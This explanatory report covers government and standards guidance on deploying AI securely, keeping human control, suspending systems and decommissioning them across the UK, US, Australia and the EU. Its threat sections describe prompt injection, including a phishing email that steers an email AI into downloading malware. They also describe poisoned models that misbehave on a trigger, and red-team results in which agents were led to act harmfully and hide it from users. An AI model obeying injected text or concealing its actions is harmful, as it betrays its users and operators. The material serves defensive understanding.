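# Principles for the secure deployment of AI systems: security, human control and shutdown across the lifecycle

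## What are the government principles for deploying AI securely, and who wrote them?

The Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government is official guidance for British public bodies on how to choose, buy, build, run and retire AI systems. The UK Government (2025) published it on 10 February 2025. The playbook is one of a group of related documents, most of them written by national cyber security agencies, on how to put an AI system into use, protect it from attack, keep people in control of it and eventually close it down. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system into use, and the developer is the organisation that creates or adapts the model or system.

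The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), led the writing of the Playbook. According to *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (GDS, 2025), more than 50 experts from GDS and the wider department contributed, as did over 20 departments and public bodies. The Playbook's acknowledgements also name Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, so companies that sell AI to the government had some part in its guidance on buying and using AI. The Playbook replaced the Generative AI Framework of January 2024, which covered only systems that produce text, images and similar content, and which its writers had called "incomplete". In May 2026 the National Audit Office (2026), which scrutinises public spending, still listed the Playbook as the document that sets the principles for AI use in government.

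### The ten Playbook principles

In brief, the principles tell public servants to:

1. know what AI is and where its limits lie;
2. use it lawfully, ethically and responsibly;
3. use it securely;
4. keep meaningful human control at the right stages;
5. manage the system through its whole life cycle;
6. pick the right tool for the job, which may turn out not to be AI;
7. work openly and with others;
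8. involve commercial colleagues, who handle buying and contracts, from the start;
9. have the skills that the work needs;
10. apply the principles together with the organisation's own policies and proper assurance, meaning checks that the system does what its owners believe it does.

Security, human control and closure come under Principles 3, 4 and 5.

Principle 3 requires a service to withstand cyber attack and comply with the government's Cyber Security Standard and its Secure by Design principles. Secure by design means building security in from the start instead of adding it to a finished system. The UK Government names four threats as specific to AI. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's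 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring AI to download malware. A perturbation attack makes small deliberate changes to an input so that the model misreads it. The fourth threat, hallucination, is a plausible but false output and, unlike the other three, needs no attacker.

Poisoning and injection call for different defences. Poisoning happens before the model reaches the deployer, often in data that a different organisation collected. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Injection arrives while the system is running, through any text the model reads. The safeguards under Principle 3 are security testing, filters for malicious content, and validation checks that catch wrong answers and data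 leaks.

Principle 4 requires public bodies to monitor the AI, to plan how to prevent harm to users, and to have people validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. The principle does not define "meaningful" human control, but a workable reading is oversight by people who have the information, time, skill and authority to change what the system does. Practitioners distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. The UK Government accepts that a chatbot that replies within seconds cannot have a human in the loop. For such systems it moves the control to other stages, through full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report a problem and trigger a human review.

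Principle 5 covers a system's lifecycle, from design and development through deployment and maintenance to end of life. A team should know how to choose a system, set it up, staff its daily maintenance, update it and "securely close it down at the end of its useful life". The team should also watch for drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour after it goes live. For example, a model that sorts letters from the public may drift when a new benefit brings in letters unlike any in its training data. The principle covers closing down in half a sentence and gives no steps, so a deployer has to turn to the security documents for that detail.

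### From the 2023 Guidelines to the 2026 agent guidance

The history of these principles starts on 27 November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The Guidelines are mainly for "providers", the organisations that build AI systems from scratch or on top of other companies' models. The reasoning was that users seldom see or know enough about a system to judge its risks, so providers should be responsible for security further down the supply chain. The four parts of the Guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, with no part on end of life.

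*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024, expands on the deployment and operation parts of the Guidelines for the benefit of organisations running AI systems that someone else developed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). The agencies intended it for systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. They excluded organisations that only use an AI system deployed by others, such as a council that subscribes to a hosted chatbot.

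DSIT meanwhile drafted a code for the whole supply chain and consulted on it from May to August 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80 per cent backed the plan to publish a voluntary code and turn it into an international standard. Support for each of the 12 draft principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Respondents were less happy with the level of detail, which 45 per cent found sufficient and 32 per cent did not. In response, DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from the IT company Kainos. DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Playbook, and added a thirteenth principle on end of life. Fewer than 15 per cent of those asked about gaps in the draft had raised the subject, but DSIT also wanted to match an OECD definition under which the AI lifecycle can include end of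 life.

At least six of the 12 draft principles had headings copied word for word from the 2023 Guidelines, such as "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". The NCSC, which led the Guidelines, also reviewed the Code's implementation guide and co-wrote the 2024 deployment guidance. Because these documents draw on one body of expert opinion, finding the same measure in three of them does not amount to three independent findings that it works.

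The Code then became a standard through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) issued the Code's content as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and counted 72 trackable items under the 13 principles. On 8 December 2025 it adopted the text as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The deadline for issuing or endorsing the text as a national standard, and for withdrawing any conflicting national standard, is 30 September 2026. Very little of the wording changed in the process. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) adds notes that link the Code's roles to those in the EU's AI Act, and its phases to an international list of lifecycle stages whose last stage is called "retirement".

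In parallel, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian Government on digital policy, released an AI technical standard for government agencies on 31 July 2025. The standard covers AI systems from initial design to decommissioning. In *Govt use of AI now guided by technical standard*, Pollock (2025) reported that it applies to systems that agencies buy as well as those they build.

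The newest documents concern agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with little or no step-by-step approval. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and its Five Eyes partners released guidance on "agentic" AI, the source of the phishing example above. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum to the Australian standard, covering agents.

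### How the Code of Practice is built

The Playbook covers law, ethics, skills and purchasing as well as security, while the Code covers only cyber security. DSIT turned down requests to add ethics, bias and safety to the Code, saying that other parts of the department deal with them. The Code groups its 13 principles into five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Staff awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat analysis and risk management; 4. Human responsibility |
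| Secure development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models |

The phase labels can mislead a deployer, because the deployment phase contains only one principle, on communication, and most of a deployer's duties fall under other phases. One of these duties, under Principle 2, is to grant the AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. This applies least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its present task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an example of breaking this rule: a calendar assistant that serves one person but can open everybody's meetings.

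Each principle is divided into numbered provisions, most of which name who has to act. DSIT defines five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it, and include contractors who install a system for a client. Data Custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. The draft called them "data controllers", but respondents pointed out that this term already has a meaning in data protection law. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The definition of the fifth group, "affected entities", is puzzling. DSIT added the group to cover people and technologies that AI affects even though they may never use it, yet the text describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on the systems' output. ETSI kept this wording, which, read literally, excludes a person who loses a benefit because of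 an AI-assisted decision.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Suppose a tax authority trains a model to flag suspicious returns and runs it on its own servers. It is a Developer because it created the model and a System Operator because it deployed it, so the provisions for both roles apply. If it had bought the system from a supplier, it would be only a System Operator, at least until it began adapting the model. One row of DSIT's table of examples lists an organisation that creates a system for in-house use as only a Developer, but the definition in the same document states explicitly that an organisation that creates and deploys a model is both.

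The Code uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for possibilities. It is voluntary, but DSIT expects organisations that choose to adhere to it to meet every "shall" provision as a minimum. For example, System Operators "shall" adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems, and they "should" ensure that they can restore a known good state. The second provision was a requirement in the draft, but DSIT changed it to a recommendation after feedback. An organisation with a tested recovery plan can therefore adhere to the Code even if it cannot return its system to a version it trusts.

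### Two meanings of shutdown

In a rollback, the deployer restores an earlier model or configuration known to be good, and the service keeps running. The NSA recommends preparing for rollback in case an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system. Shutdown goes further, and the term covers two actions that differ in purpose, speed and permanence.

An emergency stop immediately halts a running system that is causing harm or may do so. The NSA tells deployers to have a way to cut all inbound connections to an AI system during a major incident. The model, its data and its access rights stay in place, and the deployer may reconnect the system the same afternoon. A good emergency stop leaves a safe state, meaning that neither the stopped system nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. Halting a tool that sorts urgent hospital referrals does not produce a safe state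 if the referrals then pile up unread.

Decommissioning means permanently retiring a system, along with its data, access rights and dependent services. Deployers can plan it months ahead, and much of the work comes after the system stops running, because old data and credentials that still work remain valuable to attackers.

Official texts use "shut down" both for stopping a system in an emergency and for retiring it. The Digital Transformation Agency used the emergency sense when it announced its addendum on AI agents, listing "mechanisms to intervene or safely shut down systems" and describing staff who can pause or stop an agent when risks emerge. In the addendum itself, "Shut down the AI system" is the heading of a statement in *Decommission*, where agencies must retire or repurpose the computing resources, dispose of each agent's memory, and remove or reassign its tools and logs.

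The Playbook's phrase about closing a system down securely refers to decommissioning, since it applies to a system "at the end of its useful life". The UK Government uses the term "retirement" in a shorter version of the principles on its AI Knowledge Hub, a website for public sector teams. Principle 5 doesn't cover halting a live system that is causing harm. Of the ten principles, Principle 4 comes closest to an emergency stop, with its plans for preventing harm and its "strategies for meaningful intervention".

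## Who has to follow them?

Most of the documents described so far are voluntary. A company breaks no law by ignoring the UK's Code of Practice, EN 304 223, the 2023 Guidelines or the Five Eyes guidance on deployment and on agents. Governments have also written stricter rules for themselves, in which a central office instructs departments and agencies. Examples are the UK's Secure by Design policy and Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the US memorandum M-25-21, and Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government. These rules affect private companies mainly when they sell to the state. The EU's AI Act is law and binds both companies and public bodies.

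| Force | Documents | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or advisory | UK Playbook and Code of Practice; EN 304 223; 2023 Guidelines; Five Eyes guidance; Australia's AI technical standard | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule brings the text in |
| Binding on government | UK Secure by Design policy and Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard; US M-25-21; Australia's AI policy | Departments and agencies |
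| Legislation | EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies |

### What UK departments must do

The Playbook is advisory, but parts of it repeat duties that civil servants already have under other rules. One of these rules is the Secure by Design policy, which is mandatory for central government departments and their arm's-length bodies (public organisations that are partly independent of ministers). The policy covers AI systems as well as other digital services.

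The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires a public body to publish a record of what an algorithmic tool does, how it works and who is responsible for it. The requirement covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. The government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard, and later extended the requirement to arm's-length bodies that deliver services to the public. The requirement is government policy rather than legislation, and it does not apply to local councils.

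A department that launches a chatbot for benefit claimants therefore has to follow Secure by Design and publish a transparency record. It should also follow the Playbook and may choose to follow the Code.

The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) is slightly out of date. On the Code's web page, the government promised to revise the Code and its implementation guide to mirror the ETSI versions. In January 2026 the technology trade association techUK expected the change "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). On 19 May 2026, more than five months after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, the page showed no update since 31 January 2025, so the Code had not yet been aligned with the standard. This matters little in practice because the wording barely changed, but a buyer who writes either text into a contract should name the version.

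### The US memorandum M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced one from the Biden administration. It applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI that forms part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk management practices.

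Those practices apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
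- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

OMB also lists 15 categories it presumes are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, eligibility for benefits and pre-employment screening. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it and makes the final decision.

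The phrase "principal basis" is still open to interpretation. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That advice is consistent with the presumption about pre-employment screening if the AI only assists a human evaluator. An agency cannot determine this from the definition alone, because it depends on how heavily the evaluator relies on the AI.

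For each high-impact use, an agency has to carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must find another way, such as querying the service and observing its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who had no part in the development and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.
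3. Monitor performance and adverse effects, including changes in the system or in the context of its use.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and use their comments in decisions about the system.

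Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty applies to the AI function, so a benefits agency could switch off an automated fraud score and keep its case management system running. OMB leaves each agency to work out what safe discontinuation involves. It also requires agencies to have a plan for suspending poorly performing AI until they have fixed the problem, and to end the use permanently if proper mitigation is impossible.

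The Biden administration's version had already told agencies to halt non-compliant uses by December 2024, FedScoop reported when the new memorandum came out. The new memorandum in effect gave them another 16 months.

Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can. The officer may also waive one or more requirements for a specific system if the officer concludes, after a written risk assessment, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency then publishes a summary, as far as law and policy allow.

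The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further. Its revised AI directive lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses. This alarmed the experts in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The requirements hold only as long as that officer chooses not to waive them. Members of the public also have little leverage, since OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for them.

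### Australia's policy and its technical standard

Australia's policy first took effect on 1 September 2024, and a second version followed on 15 December 2025. It is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities (broadly, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government), with exceptions for defence and the intelligence community. Agencies must name officials accountable for AI and publish statements about how they use it. The second version added an internal register of AI uses and an impact assessment for uses within its scope.

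The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is responsible for both the policy and the AI technical standard. DTA (2026) describes the standard's addendum on agents as a "best practice approach" that complements the policy. The policy sets out who is accountable for a system, while the standard explains how to design, run and retire it. Australia's detailed instructions on stopping and decommissioning AI are therefore in the less binding document.

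### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of them. The Act calls the developer a "provider" but uses "deployer" in much the same sense as others in the field.

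According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it;
- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them;
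- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Public authorities must also register their use of the system. If they find that the system itself is missing from the EU database, they may not use it.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a system when it has reason to consider that the system, even when used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a city follows the manual for a system that ranks applicants for social housing, and staff notice that disabled applicants keep ranking lower than they should. The city must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay. It must do so even without proof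 of harm, and it may not keep the system running while the provider looks for a fix. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Suspension is a form of emergency stop. Article 26 doesn't cover what the city should use while the system is suspended, and it has no general rule on decommissioning. It does require deletion in one narrow case. If police use facial recognition or similar software on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, and the authority that must approve the search refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

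Article 27 gives some deployers a further duty. Public authorities must assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and so must organisations that plan to use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and moved it. The text of Article 26 did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the law by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the same new dates for deployers:

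| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last two rows concern systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant start date. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could use it indefinitely without coming under Article 26 if the tool's design never changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so it also covers a copy that a company buys in 2029, provided that the provider lawfully sold the first copy before the start date and has not altered the design. A vendor that wants to keep existing customers exempt therefore has a reason not to change the design.

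One deployer duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Union weakened it in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms most.

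National authorities will supervise most deployers, and each member state sets its own penalties, which may include fines and warnings.

### How voluntary text gains force

Procurement is the quickest way to make a code binding. A supplier with no statutory duty to follow the code becomes bound by it when it signs a contract that includes it. US agencies have used this route heavily. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, and JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI. A later memorandum requires vendors to provide user guides, a way for users to give feedback, and documents on training, risk mitigation and test scores. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies to match, according to GovCIO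 Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, then issued a standard AI contract clause around the start of October 2026. It used a "deviation", a departure from the normal text of the procurement regulations. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found some earlier commenters relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. In the UK, DSIT recorded that a few respondents to the consultation on the Code suggested that the government promote it through its own purchasing.

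Technical standards can gain force through the law. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised only when its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, so EN 304 223 does not bring this presumption simply by being a European Standard. Under the 2026 amendments, high-risk systems also count as meeting the Act's cyber security requirements if they meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

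A standard also needs an agreed way to check whether somebody has met it, and TS 104 216, a conformity assessment document, is meant to provide one for EN 304 223. The September 2025 draft reproduced in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) refers to TS 104 216 in the present tense, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. Without it, a deployer can declare that it follows EN 304 223, but an outside assessor has no dedicated ETSI method for testing the claim. TS 104 216 is separate from TS 104 008, a general method for checking AI systems continuously as they change, which ETSI (2026) launched in January 2026.

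Such a document can lead to product testing, as one did for connected household devices. ETSI wrote a baseline security standard for these devices and then a specification for testing products against it. Testing under that specification became a possible way to get Germany's IT Security Label, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. The label gave manufacturers a commercial reason to comply with the voluntary standard.

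The remaining route is liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in February 2024 for its chatbot's bad advice. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's answer that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

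The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts. Its reasoning is still a problem for any deployer that hopes to blame the software, because it rests on the ordinary law of negligence and needs no AI statute. A claimant in a later case could use a published code as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. The tribunal did not have to decide that point, so we can only guess how much weight a court would give to the UK Code. Following a standard is not a complete defence. The British edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

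### Should the rules be binding?

The UK consultation is the best available record of what organisations wanted. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about DSIT's plan, 80 per cent supported it, 11 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent did not know. The question covered the code and the standard together, so it did not measure support for voluntary rules specifically. Some opponents wanted mandatory requirements immediately, while others saw no need for a new standard.

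Many organisations worried about cost. Of 65 that answered a question about it, 62 per cent expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them and 15 per cent did not. Very few gave figures. DSIT accepted that the Code would bring costs but believed that a successful attack would cost more. It kept the Code voluntary, citing the support for its plan, and declined to add more detailed provisions to avoid making the text prescriptive. DSIT had analysed the alternatives and found that regulation would be burdensome, especially for smaller companies. However, the government promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which would leave ordinary deployers under the voluntary Code.

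American officials make a similar case for lighter rules. In the White House (2025) announcement of the two OMB memoranda, Lynne Parker of its science and technology office welcomed the removal of "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, from the office of the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in AI adoption. Both were defending rules that bind agencies, so they were arguing for fewer requirements and faster approval, and their argument doesn't show that voluntary rules work.

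The timetable supports the claim that voluntary texts move faster. DSIT's draft code became a European Standard in about 19 months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first high-risk duties for deployers will apply 40 months later. The European Union explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law to change the dates, whereas Australia could respond to the arrival of AI agents by publishing an addendum.

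The argument for binding rules starts from uneven uptake. Careful organisations tend to adopt a voluntary code and careless ones can ignore it, so people get the least protection where they need it most. The European Union says the purpose of common rules is "a consistent and high level of protection", and a minority of the UK respondents wanted at least some of the Code's requirements made mandatory. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that federal guidance on risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress is disproportionately important for building trust in government AI.

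The evidence so far suggests that binding rules work better against careless deployers, but only once they apply and only where nobody can waive them. A middle course would be to put into law the few duties that depend least on the technology, such as suspending a system that may be dangerous and telling the regulator, and leave the engineering detail to standards that experts can revise. The AI Act already has roughly this design, but the 2026 delay showed its weakness when the legal duties ended up waiting for the standards.

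## What must be done before a system goes live?

Before launching an AI system, a deployer has to decide whether AI is necessary, write down the purpose and risks, model the threats, check its suppliers, list its assets, limit the system's permissions, test the system, and record the decision to launch. Principles 2, 3 and 5 to 9 of the UK Code of Practice cover every step except the launch decision. The table lists what DSIT asks of a System Operator, the Code's term for a deployer.

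| Step | Provisions | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the need, purpose and risks | 2.1 | Shall document the problem, the security risks and the mitigations |
| Model the threats | 3.1, 3.1.3 | Shall analyse threats and apply controls; should cover AI-specific attacks |
| Check suppliers | 2.4, 2.7, 7.2 | Shall carry out due diligence and justify any poorly documented model; should ensure that the supplier follows the Code |
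| List the assets | 5.1, 5.2 | Shall keep an inventory, and track and authenticate the assets |
| Limit permissions | 2.6, 6.1 | Shall grant only the access that the function requires |
| Obtain documentation | 8.1, 8.1.2 | Developer shall keep an audit trail and publish hashes, and should share the audit trail |
| Test | 7.3, 9.2, 9.2.1 | Shall re-run evaluations and test before deployment; should use independent testers |
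| Record the decision to launch | None | None |

### Deciding whether to use AI

Provision 2.1 requires an organisation to write down the problem it wants to solve, but not to compare AI with other solutions. In the Playbook, the UK Government says teams considering generative AI should ask whether a solution without AI, or a traditional machine learning model trained for one purpose, would work just as well. In its guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds the option of reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, which may be less risky than handing them to an agent. For example, a council whose staff copy details from one form to another could merge the forms.

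The team will need the written purpose later, when it limits the system to the access its function requires. A purpose such as "answer questions about parking permits" lets the team rule out access to council tax records, whereas "improve customer service" is too broad to rule out any access.

### Choosing a deployment pattern

The UK Government compares several ways of deploying AI, which differ in how much the deployer controls, what data it hands over and how much security work it takes on.

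| Pattern | What the deployer controls | What leaves its hands | What it must secure itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public application, such as the ChatGPT website | Little beyond its instructions to staff | Everything that staff type in | Staff behaviour: no official information unless it is public or cleared for publication |
| Embedded feature, such as Microsoft Copilot | Whether to adopt it, and which data it can reach | Depends on the vendor's design | Access rights, extensions and plugins |
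| API, a connection from the deployer's own software to a provider's model | The software around the model, including filters and logs | Every prompt, with any data attached to it | The software, the filters and the logs |
| Privately hosted model | The model, its data and the infrastructure | Nothing, if the hosting is sound | Everything, including updates and hosting tools |

An API gives a deployer much more control than a public application, because the deployer's own code sits between the user and the model. That code can remove personal data, block suspicious content and log each exchange. However, the provider still receives the data and may keep it for a time. Managed hosting platforms such as Amazon Bedrock fall between an API and private hosting. The platform's owner runs the infrastructure but does not guarantee that other companies' models on it are safe.

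Embedded AI features often expose existing problems. Suppose a department has left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, in a folder that nobody visits. An AI search tool will find it when an employee asks about pay. The UK Government therefore tells organisations to review all access rights before they switch on such a tool, and to keep reviewing them.

Private hosting keeps data under the deployer's control, but it does not protect a model from malicious input. A model that summarises emails on the department's own servers is as exposed to a malicious email as one in a supplier's data centre.

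### Modelling the threats

In threat modelling, a team identifies what enters a system, what the system can reach, who might abuse it and what would happen if they succeeded. The team then chooses a control for each serious route of attack. The NCSC's most recent advice, an interim blog post of 20 August 2026, followed several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the agency wants organisations to model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services before deployment, and to choose controls based on the results.

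A threat model depends on an accurate inventory, so the Code asks for a list of assets and the connections between them. For an AI system, the list should cover models, datasets, prompts and the other systems that the AI can call. The Code also requires a new review of the risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Deployers may weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. If a Developer cannot fix a threat, it must tell the System Operator, who must tell the users.

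The main attacks on AI each push the design in a different direction:

- **Data poisoning** favours small models trained on data that the deployer knows. With a bought model, it is hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with it, because a poisoned model may work normally until a particular input triggers the bad behaviour.
- **Data leakage** limits what a deployer should use for training. The UK Government advises assuming that an attacker could extract any training data. A trained model also cannot remember who may see which document, so a department should never train one on files with different access rights. It can instead have the system search only the files that the current user may open, and pass the results to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.
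- **Perturbation attacks** call for training on deliberately altered inputs, such as medical scans with added noise.
- **Insecure tools** are often an easier target than the model. In one Playbook scenario a data scientist installs a hosting tool whose default settings open it to the internet without a password and give it administrator rights. A hacker uses it to enter the organisation's network.

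### Why filters cannot stop prompt injection

Prompt injection has the largest effect on design because it has no complete fix. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, a hacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which parts of a query are data, which it will then never run as commands. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it.

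Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make prompt injection harder, but the model still has to interpret the marks and the text together. Filters for known malicious phrases do worse, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and concludes that complete prevention may never be possible. Consistent with this, the NCSC advised organisations in August 2026 not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

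Large-scale testing supports the warning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and AI developers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through the emails, files and web pages the models were reading. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

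These rates could overstate or understate the risk. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

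Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, show that persistence and setting both matter, and that the setting made more difference than safeguards. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

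Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for such attacks. But a deployer can't assume that its own model is equally robust. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, an AI judge found that 19.6 per cent of attacked runs across the tested models had gone wrong, and a simpler rule-based check found 15.4 per cent. The models included older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini, which many existing products may still use.

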